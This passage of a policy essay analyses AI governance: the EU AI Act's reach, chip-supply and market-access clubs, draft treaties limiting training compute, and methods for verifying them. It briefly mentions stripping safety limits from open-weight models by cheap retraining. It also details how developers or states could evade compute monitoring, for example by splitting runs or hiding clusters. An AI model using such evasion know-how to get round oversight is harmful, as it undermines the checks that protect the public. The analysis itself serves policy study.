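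China controls entry to its own market. Under rules in force since August 2023, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must register it and pass a security assessment. Regulators have approved several hundred services. Much of the assessment concerns political content, but it could also include tests for dangerous abilities. The rules do not cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they have the same gap as Europe's.

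They also give Beijing little hold over the leading American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so they have no Chinese sales to lose.

### Models that nobody sells

A developer can avoid market-access rules by using a model only internally, for example to write software, run experiments and help design the next model. The model would earn nothing directly from customers but could still cause harm, as the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing did. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights in the EU, but it does not extend this exemption to models with systemic risk.

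For a company like OpenAI, this is mainly a gap in the law. OpenAI has European revenue that the Commission can threaten, and the EU could make the right to sell any model depend on how the company handles its unreleased ones. A laboratory that sells nothing is much harder to reach, because even with a new law the EU would have no sales to restrict. Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars with a plan to release no product until it had built a superintelligent system.

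A developer that trains a model in Texas or Inner Mongolia must still give the EU its documents and test results if it later offers the model in Europe. But by then the training is over, and the EU can only keep the model off its market. Only a government with authority over the data centre or its supply of chips can enforce a rule against the training itself.

The AI Act does not cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. EU members insisted on this exemption because they regard defence as a national matter. Covering foreign armies would have made little difference, since they have no European customers to lose.

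### Open-weight models

The AI Act lets developers that release an open-weight model under a free and open-source licence skip some of the documentation and go without a representative. Neither exemption applies to models that present a systemic risk, so the law covers the most powerful open models in full.

The law would be hard to enforce against a developer with no presence in Europe. Suppose a Chinese start-up with no European office publishes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the model is good at finding weaknesses in hospital computers. The Commission can demand a risk assessment and impose a fine, but it would have the same trouble collecting the fine as privacy regulators have had with Clearview. It can also demand that the start-up withdraw the model, but even if the start-up took down the file, everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working copy.

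The Commission could turn to intermediaries. Hugging Face has staff in Paris and could remove the model from its site, and cloud companies could stop offering it. European businesses would probably obey an order not to build it into their products, which would protect their customers. None of this would stop a criminal from running a copy.

People can also change an open model after its release, for example by training it to ignore its safety limits. Under Commission guidelines, whoever modifies a model takes on the original developer's role only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that would be

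10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Removing a model's safety limits takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever does it rarely counts as a developer under the Act.

Market access can still influence an open-weight developer that also sells products or services, such as Alibaba, which has European cloud customers. The best time for a regulator to act is before such a company releases a model, because neither side can undo the release afterwards.

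### Would developers leave Europe?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would try to comply with the draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

The arithmetic suggests why a large developer would stay. Take an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU:

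EU turnover: €40 billion ÷ 5 = €8 billion a year

maximum fine: €40 billion × 0.03 = €1.2 billion

€1.2 billion ÷ €8 billion = 15% of a year's EU turnover

The company takes in that much from European customers in about 55 days, so it would rather pay one fine than leave the market. If compliance is cheap, it would rather comply than pay. But if a safety rule delayed its next model by several months while rivals went ahead, the delay could cost it far more than €1.2 billion. It might then break the rule and pay the fine, unless the Commission was also prepared to order the model off the market.

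Leaving the European market costs a company less when it is short of chips. Serving European customers takes computing power, and a developer with more demand than it can meet could sell that computing power to customers elsewhere. It would lose little revenue until it had enough chips to serve everyone.

So far companies have held back products from the EU without leaving its market. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023, and in the EU ten months later. In 2024 Meta released open-weight models that could process images, under a licence that did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Because the files were on the internet, the licence did more to protect Meta than to keep the models out of Europe.

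Europe has less leverage over AI developers than it had over search engines and social networks, because it wants access to the most capable models for its own security. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. A regulator that depends on a company for such access may be reluctant to threaten to exclude it from the European market.

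A developer's home government can also order a product off the market. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that the Commission was left to assess the consequences for European users and to warn that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission has been working through requests and replies since August, and must also consider the threat of American retaliation.

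### One model for the world, or a separate one for Europe?

Whether the AI Act changes what developers do outside Europe depends largely on one of Bradford's conditions, that making separate versions costs more than following the EU rule everywhere. With AI, that depends on which part of the work a rule concerns:

| What the rule requires | Could a developer do it only for Europe? |
|---|---|
| Leaving certain works out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
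| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | Hardly, because the same parameters serve every market |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | No, but it can release the model elsewhere before the tests are finished |
| Refusing certain requests | Yes, with a filter for European accounts |
| Labelling AI-made pictures | Yes, according to the user's location |

Developers don't want to pay for a frontier training run twice, so rules about training and security should have the strongest effect abroad. This is encouraging for safety, because most of the duties on models with systemic risk are of this kind. If a developer tests a model for the AI Office and discovers that the model can help build a weapon, the finding also applies to the same model sold in America and India. The Act does not require the developer to address the danger in those countries, but its executives could no longer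 claim to be unaware of it.

When a European rule governs what users see, a developer can easily comply only in Europe, as OpenAI did in 2023 with its objection form. A developer can also release a single model to everyone except Europeans, as Meta's licence shows, in which case the rule has no effect abroad.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, makes the case that the effect is strong. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. The article argues that running separate systems for managing AI risks would be too complicated for a global company, and that following the strictest law is safer. That is plausible, but the figure does not show that any of these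 companies changed a product outside Europe, since a company can mention a law in its annual report simply because the law might cost it money.

Almada expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR had. He doubts it is always stricter than other countries' laws, and where it is not, complying with it would not satisfy regulators elsewhere. He also expects companies that find the rules burdensome to lobby against them abroad or avoid them with separate products. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, puts more weight on governments. Many want their own language models and AI companies, and the United States and China are competing through subsidies and export controls, so the EU's large market gives it less influence than it did over online shops and social networks. He still thinks the market is as attractive for AI as it was for those services.

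Almada and Mok are more persuasive about governments copying the law than about companies following it. The leading American developers signed the code despite their own government's hostility to European regulation, and their compliance work mostly concerns models they sell worldwide. California and New York now ask for some of the same things, which makes a single worldwide procedure more attractive but obscures how much of that procedure is due to Brussels.

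Other governments have copied only parts of the EU's approach. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign developers to appoint a local representative, much as the EU does, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

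## How could chip supply and market access enforce an international agreement?

A country that copies another's AI rule can still enforce it weakly, as South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 shows. An international agreement would need to give governments a reason to enforce its rules at home. One idea is a club in which only states that adopt and enforce the agreed rules may buy advanced chips from other members and sell AI products to them. The club would use chip supply and market access to put pressure on governments instead of companies, much as the EU uses adequacy decisions to reward a whole country for its privacy law.

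### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries, while national regulators supervised companies. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In the paper's sketch, the regulator would license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, companies that train on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

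Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

Civil aviation is the model for enforcing an agreement through market access. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses other countries' supervision. If the FAA finds it inadequate, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States, and the EU and China have related policies. An airline can therefore lose routes because of its government's failings, which gives it a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

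Certifying countries also protects secrets. American developers would not want foreign inspectors to study their training methods, and under this scheme only American regulators would. However, the international organisation would see less, and a government could supervise a favoured company leniently. Trager and colleagues also limit the scheme to civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its defence ministry trained a dangerous model.

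### Making members punish outsiders

Punishing a country that breaks an agreement costs exporters sales, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Members would enforce the bans by default, and those who wanted to stop would have to organise a change in the rules.

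Trade bans work well against a small member but badly against the largest. If the United States left, the remaining members would have to stop buying its AI products and stop selling it inputs, or else abandon the bans. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

The bans would also have to comply with world trade law, which has exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel would ask how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is available. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed bans to pass. A defeat would matter less than it once did, because the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019 and a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing.

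### Tying chips to cloud oversight

A country can import chips legally and then rent them to anyone. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four duties for companies that supply computing power: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records of large users, verifying who those users are and roughly what they are doing, and cutting off those who break the rules. A developer with its own data centres would have the same duties towards itself, so it could not avoid them by calling its training runs internal.

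Their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move their work to places with laxer oversight. Members could address this by selling advanced chips only to countries that imposed the four duties. A lax country would then soon have few good chips to rent out.

A customer could still divide a training run among several cloud companies, finishing one part before starting the next, so that none saw a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to check how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. The American rule of November 2026 already makes some chip licences depend on the nationality of a data centre's customers, whereas a club would make them depend on whether those customers obey the agreed rules.

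### Blacklisting countries over money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. It issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and assessors from other countries examine whether each government has put them into law and whether the laws work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list", and the worst cases, in recent years North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, go on a "black list".

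Banks do most of the enforcing. Their regulators expect them to run extra checks on customers in listed countries, and many banks decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of its GDP when it is on the grey list.

This pressure has changed many laws. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they add that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess. This would be a serious weakness in an AI club. A government can pass the required law, appoint a regulator and then do very little, and a single dangerous model could cause more harm than a single laundered payment.

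The task force has also been more cautious with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist the country despite Ukraine's requests. It decides by consensus, so a few governments can block action against an ally.

### Refrigerators and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties agreed not to trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and not to import products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined reduced the market open to outsiders, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

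Trade limits were one of several reasons the treaty worked. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the US government estimated that the treaty would save Americans far more in avoided skin cancer than it cost them. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay these countries' additional costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Under an AI agreement, a developer forbidden to train a larger model would have no obvious substitute for it, whereas a refrigerator maker could switch to another coolant.

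The protocol also shows the limits of an import ban. It required the parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board cleaned with them looks like any other. They would have the same difficulty with a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model. Certified countries could block an AI service or a device with a model inside, but probably not everything that AI had helped to make.

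### Export controls by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China. They agree on lists of goods to control, and each government decides whether to approve a sale. Members tell one another about licences they refuse, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot try others unnoticed. But a member may still approve a sale that another has refused, without penalty.

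The Wassenaar Arrangement's Cold War predecessor let each member veto the others' sales of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. This stricter rule was possible because the members had a common adversary, whereas Wassenaar includes governments that regard one another as threats.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has been useful as a technical reference, and many countries' export laws, including the EU's, follow its lists. It has been much less useful for advanced chips because any member, including Russia, can block an addition to the lists. The United States therefore imposed its October 2022 controls alone, then negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan. Other governments have since adopted matching controls in smaller groups, for example on quantum computers in 2024.

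Trager and colleagues cite research that found most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance did best. The three precedents fit this pattern, but the pattern may overstate the effect of penalties, because governments are more willing to attach penalties to a treaty they already intend to keep.

### A button to pause large training runs

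*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these ideas in a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to stop training runs above an agreed threshold. The controls include technical limits built into chips, a registry that would track each chip from the factory to its current owner, and regulations on who may make and buy chips.

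An international council would decide which chips need an export licence, sort buyers into classes and set how many chips each buyer may have. National agencies would issue the licences. The paper takes this division of labour from the Wassenaar Arrangement, but calls for binding commitments because governments and companies would gain too much by breaking voluntary ones.

It would also limit how many AI chips the world makes. Governments would give their manufacturers annual quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for makers of controlled drugs. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its licence or its supply of chipmaking machines. The paper suggests the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU's members for this. China is not on that list, so Huawei's Chinese suppliers would be free to expand unless it joined too.

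Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Markets Act as evidence that well-resourced governments can make even the largest technology companies comply. Google's redesign of its search page supports this, but the Commission was enforcing its own law in its own market, so the case is weak evidence that a club of governments could make another government limit its chip production. They also cite the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Such checks are closer to what a club would ask of cloud companies.

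The paper suggests a useful way to keep thresholds up to date. Regulators would adjust the threshold whenever a model matched the previous best performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. This requires reliable tests, so the paper recommends a wide safety margin until better tests exist.

Ansari criticises this framework and similar international proposals for depending on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters inside chips. The export licences and production quotas don't need such technology, so governments could begin with them.

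### A draft treaty against superintelligence

A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide the text of a treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, perhaps for decades. It sets these limits:

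| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ceiling on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without an exception.

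Within 120 days, members would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared sites open to inspectors. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose this limit by working out what someone could do with a hidden cluster just below it. Using 8-bit operations at half the chips' peak speed:

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

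10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 7 days

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

The owner could pass the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the ceiling. For comparison, the amount of computing power that the American rule of November 2026 counts as "significant" is about 47 times as large.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. According to estimates the draft relies on, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To provide the same level of safety, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall at the same rate, to less than a single chip within three years. The draft therefore also bans research into more capable general AI, which would be much harder to police than chips.

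Members of the agreement would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a member. The rule for machines is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after it left the agreement. Taiwan, which many states do not recognise, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

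The United States and China would form the executive council, though they could admit others. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow these two, either to gain security and access to AI or to avoid sanctions. The draft permits cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

This structure would constrain third countries more effectively than it would constrain the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of a site on its territory. The other could still respond on its own, but with much the same sanctions and threats that it has today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with less demanding steps such as transparency.

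### What is chip access worth to a country?

Whether a club can make a country comply depends on what the country would lose outside it. Take a country that imports all its chips. All the figures here are invented:

- Access to advanced chips is worth $8 billion a year to its economy.
- Outside the club it could still get 20% of this value, from smuggled chips and weaker ones.
- Selling AI services to members is worth $2 billion a year.
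- Obeying the agreement costs $3 billion a year, for regulators, inspections and forbidden projects.

gain from joining = 8 × (1 − 0.2) + 2 − 3 = $5.4 billion a year

The same sum comes out very differently for a state that makes its own chips, or one that controls the supply:

| $ billions a year | Chip importer | State with its own chip industry | State that controls the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
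| Value of advanced chips | 8 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of that value available outside the club | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| AI sales to members | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost of complying | 3 | 25 | 40 |
| Gain from joining | 5.4 | −7 | −35 |

The last two states have large AI industries, so they would give up more under an agreement that restricts training. They would also lose few or no chips by staying out, so the threat of losing chips would not persuade either to join. They might still join if they valued other countries' restraint highly enough, but that threat would not be what held them to the agreement.

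No real country fits the last column exactly. The United States controls Nvidia but depends on factories in Taiwan, which depends on American military support. China falls between the first two columns, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. But the United States already denies China its best chips, so a club could offer China more than it could threaten to take away.

The importer would stay out only if it could get more than seven-eighths of the chips' value elsewhere. That could happen if China began exporting good AI chips in large numbers, which Huawei cannot yet do.

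A threat to withhold chips also works slowly, because a member that breaks the agreement keeps the chips it has. Suppose that the importer leaves the club, and that a fifth of its $6.4 billion advantage from club chips disappears each year as they age. If it lost only its chip supply, leaving would bring it:

first year: 3 − 1.28 = a gain of $1.72 billion

second year: 3 − 2.56 = a gain of $0.44 billion

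third year: 3 − 3.84 = a loss of $0.84 billion

It would be better off for two years, which is long enough for a forbidden training run. Losing $2 billion of AI sales as well would turn the first year's gain into a loss of $0.28 billion. A club therefore has good reason to restrict both market access and chip supply, since losing sales hurts immediately and the harm from losing chips grows over time.

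### Who would write the rules?

A club can look like a few rich countries imposing their rules on everyone else. The Financial Action Task Force already faces this complaint because a small group of mostly wealthy countries writes its standards, while most countries on its grey list are poorer. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule met similar resistance.

Trager and colleagues want the board of their organisation to include countries without advanced AI, as well as technical experts and civil society. They mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves ten board seats for whichever countries are currently the most advanced in nuclear technology. Under a similar rule for AI, a country that caught up would gain influence. The leading AI states would still have more say than others, but they might not join otherwise. A club of like-minded countries would be quicker to start, and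 its members would trust one another more. But it would have less legitimacy, and outsiders would feel less obliged to follow its standards.

Scher and colleagues openly base their council on power. They respond to the objection that their treaty could help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. A halt, they argue, would give the public time to build better institutions. That is a fair argument for slowing down, but it does not explain why India or Brazil should accept a veto held by the United States and China.

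### What would poorer countries get?

Most countries have very little AI computing power. According to figures Gomes cites, China and the United States together host 49 public cloud regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world hosts 52. A poor country might have to pay for a new regulator before it had an AI industry to regulate. If it failed certification, it could lose the chance to build that industry.

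Gomes also thinks restrictions can reduce safety. People who cannot get computing power legally may turn to smugglers, to foreign providers with weak oversight, or to open-weight models that run on ordinary computers. Gomes expects more of them to stay under supervision if they have a lawful alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. This would not stop people who want to avoid supervision, but smugglers would have fewer other customers.

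The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would check companies for any government that asked, so a small country could regulate without the cost of hiring its own specialists. In aviation, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train its officials after an audit found problems there in 2016.

Judging by the ozone fund, help with regulation would probably not be enough, and members would also have to pay for some of the computing power that poorer countries want. This would serve the richer members' interests too, because a country that received subsidised computing power would have something to lose if the club cut it off. A country with no AI data centres loses little today if the club refuses to sell it chips, so the threat alone gives it hardly any reason to join.

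## Could a breach be detected?

A club of states can punish only the breaches it discovers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification, the work of checking whether members keep an agreement, into three tasks:

1. Keep the data centres that inspectors already monitor within the rules.
2. Bring every new AI chip under monitoring.
3. Find the chips that somebody has already hidden.

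Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements under these tasks and found that most of the effort had gone into supervising known data centres. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### Supervising known data centres

In the strictest proposals, members would declare their AI chips when they joined and move them into monitored buildings, where inspectors would have permanent access. The inspectors could count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and make sure nobody carried anything out, but they still would not know what the chips were doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations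 without special tools.

The simplest tools are meters on the power supply and the network. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step and exchanging results, often for weeks. Chips that answer customers' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. Software can use these differences to guess what a cluster is doing, much as cloud companies already detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that detection is easiest under a simple rule, such as a ban on all new training. If a treaty allowed some experiments and banned others, the two could look the same on a meter.

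Inspectors can also attach network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Taps have a political advantage over security features inside the chip, because Chinese inspectors would not have to trust an American processor and American inspectors would not have to trust a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* both describe designs that do not need chips trusted by both sides.

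### Repeating part of a training run

A power meter can show that training took place, but not which data the developer used or whether the declared program is the one that ran. Inspectors can check both by repeating some of the training.

During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each copy, along with fingerprints of the code and data. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the number, but nobody can work out the file from the number, so the developer commits to the files without revealing them. Later the inspectors pick a few intervals at random, and the developer has to produce the files for them. The inspectors check these files against the fingerprints, then rerun the training for each interval to see whether it results in the next saved copy.

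They don't need to repeat much. Suppose that a run has 1,000 intervals, that the developer has lied about 5% of them, and that the inspectors repeat 60:

chance of missing every false interval = 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would catch the lie about 95% of the time, using 6% of the original run's compute. But if only one interval in the thousand were false, the same 60 checks would find it 6% of the time. Chips also introduce tiny rounding differences when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to accept results that are close but not identical, and a cheat could try to hide false results within that margin.

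A more basic limit is that re-running only tests work the developer has declared. A developer who declares nine runs honestly and conceals a tenth will pass every check. Inspectors therefore also need evidence of everything the chips did, which the network taps and power meters are meant to provide.

If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could have it switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that members have the technical means to supervise known chips, since at worst they could cut the power to all of them. The engineering argument is reasonable, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Inspectors can cut the power only while the host government lets them into the building. A government could expel them, as North Korea did with international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and 2009, although that would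 at least warn the other members.

### Following new chips from the factory

So few companies make advanced AI chips that inspectors could record every chip at the factory, then check it again after testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. A chip that disappeared along the way would leave a gap in the count. Inspectors could also compare the number of processors with sales by the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, since the two should match.

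Financial investigators can help when chips can no longer be traced physically. Payment records for a large shipment may reveal a buyer with no obvious means or business. Megaspeed, for instance, had very little cash shortly before it began buying chips worth billions.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that would take about a year to put in place. They would establish whether a chip is still where it should be, whether its users are legitimate, and whether those users are using it for something forbidden. BIS, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for American export controls but suggest they could also help monitor an international agreement.

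Koopmanschap and Barten think a full tracking system would be enough today, because governments could halt chip production if tracking failed. The system would succeed only if a very small share of chips went missing. Nvidia's output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s, so a 1% loss would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, or 23 clusters of 10,000.

Tracking would also have to include Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, but nobody can force Huawei's suppliers to stop without China's consent. They are less concerned about secret factories for now, because they consider a plant for frontier AI chips too large and complex to build in secret.

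### How many chips can anyone find?

If members tracked every new chip successfully, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Public information gives some idea of how that search would go. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide:

| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 million | 100% |
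| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has located | About 3 million | 15% |

Epoch AI searched only for large sites, using only public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could order the known owners to declare the rest of their chips, so the low share of chips located matters less than the 4.5 million chips outside the traced total. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of these to China. The others belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

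Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips untraced. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million chips would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000. Tracing also depends on honest records, but the buyer on paper may be only a go-between, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

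### What a satellite can see

Analysts recognise a data centre from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Chips turn all the electricity they use into heat, and 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. A building for that many chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it has cooling towers or large chillers usually found on far bigger buildings. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital.

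Electricity records become less useful in the same way. They show a data centre as a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but other businesses have loads like that. The last column below gives the time each cluster would need for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, at 40% of its peak speed:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Data centres at least this large | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
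|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for so small a building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital's or hotel's | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 8 years |

Factories, cryptocurrency mines and other heavy users of electricity add to the number of places to check. The United States alone has millions of businesses with a demand of about 0.1 megawatts.

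The satellite limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest facility that anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

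The limit also assumes that owners are not trying to hide their sites. An owner who tries can weaken most of these signals at a site of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The American rule on remote access applies above about 760 H100s, a thirteenth of the satellite limit. BIS can set its limit this low because it relies on data-centre operators to identify their customers and does not have to locate the data centres itself. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require members to declare every cluster above 16 H100s, and no satellite could find one that small.

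### Informers

The people who work on a secret cluster are often the best hope of finding it. It needs engineers, suppliers and officials, and any of them might report it. Scher suggests paying informers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer on a secret state project would risk much more than an accountant at an American bank, so Scher would also offer asylum to informers and their families.

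Informers cost little and require no new technology. But a small site employs few people, and a government can choose ones it trusts. Nobody can calculate the chance that one of them will come forward, so a treaty that relied on informers could deter cheating but could never give members firm proof that nobody was cheating.

### The shrinking cluster

All these limits concern the number of chips, but the danger comes from what a developer can do with them. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, such as improving the model's design, selecting better training data, or training the model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation).

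Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold fall each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use in their draft. The estimate covers models up to 2023, so the current rate may differ. It may also differ between large and small clusters, since research that Scher and colleagues cite found that some of the most important improvements depend on the scale of training.

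Suppose that a dangerous ability takes a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to develop today and that this requirement falls threefold each year. The same ability would take:

after about 2 years: 10,000 H100-equivalents, the satellite limit

after about 4½ years: 760, the American limit on remote access

after about 8 years: 16, the limit in the draft treaty

More efficient chips make the search harder still. A satellite detects the effects of heat, so if a new generation of chips does twice as many operations per watt, a 10-megawatt building holds twice the computing power and looks the same from above.

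Lowering the threshold makes the other two tasks harder, but less so than the search for hidden chips, which depends on traces that get fainter as clusters get smaller. Inspectors have to supervise more owners and account for more chips, which costs more, but they know where those chips are and can check a small data centre with the methods they use for a large one.

Nor can members simply wait for hidden chips to wear out. If a fifth of them failed each year while compute requirements fell threefold, the remaining chips could do the work of

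0.8 × 3 = 2.4

times as many chips a year earlier. A hidden cluster would become more dangerous with age.

The threshold members choose therefore matters a great deal. Two of the eight proposals, by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to reach that threshold, and even one of 100,000 would need more than nine months. The ban in the draft treaty starts at 10^24 FLOP, which the smaller cluster could reach in three days. A high threshold is much easier to enforce at first, but if the compute needed for the same work falls by two-thirds each year, work that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take only 10^24 in a little over six years.

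### Checking a ban on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better methods, because these allow smaller clusters. In June 2026 Scher published a separate study of how members might verify compliance with such a ban.

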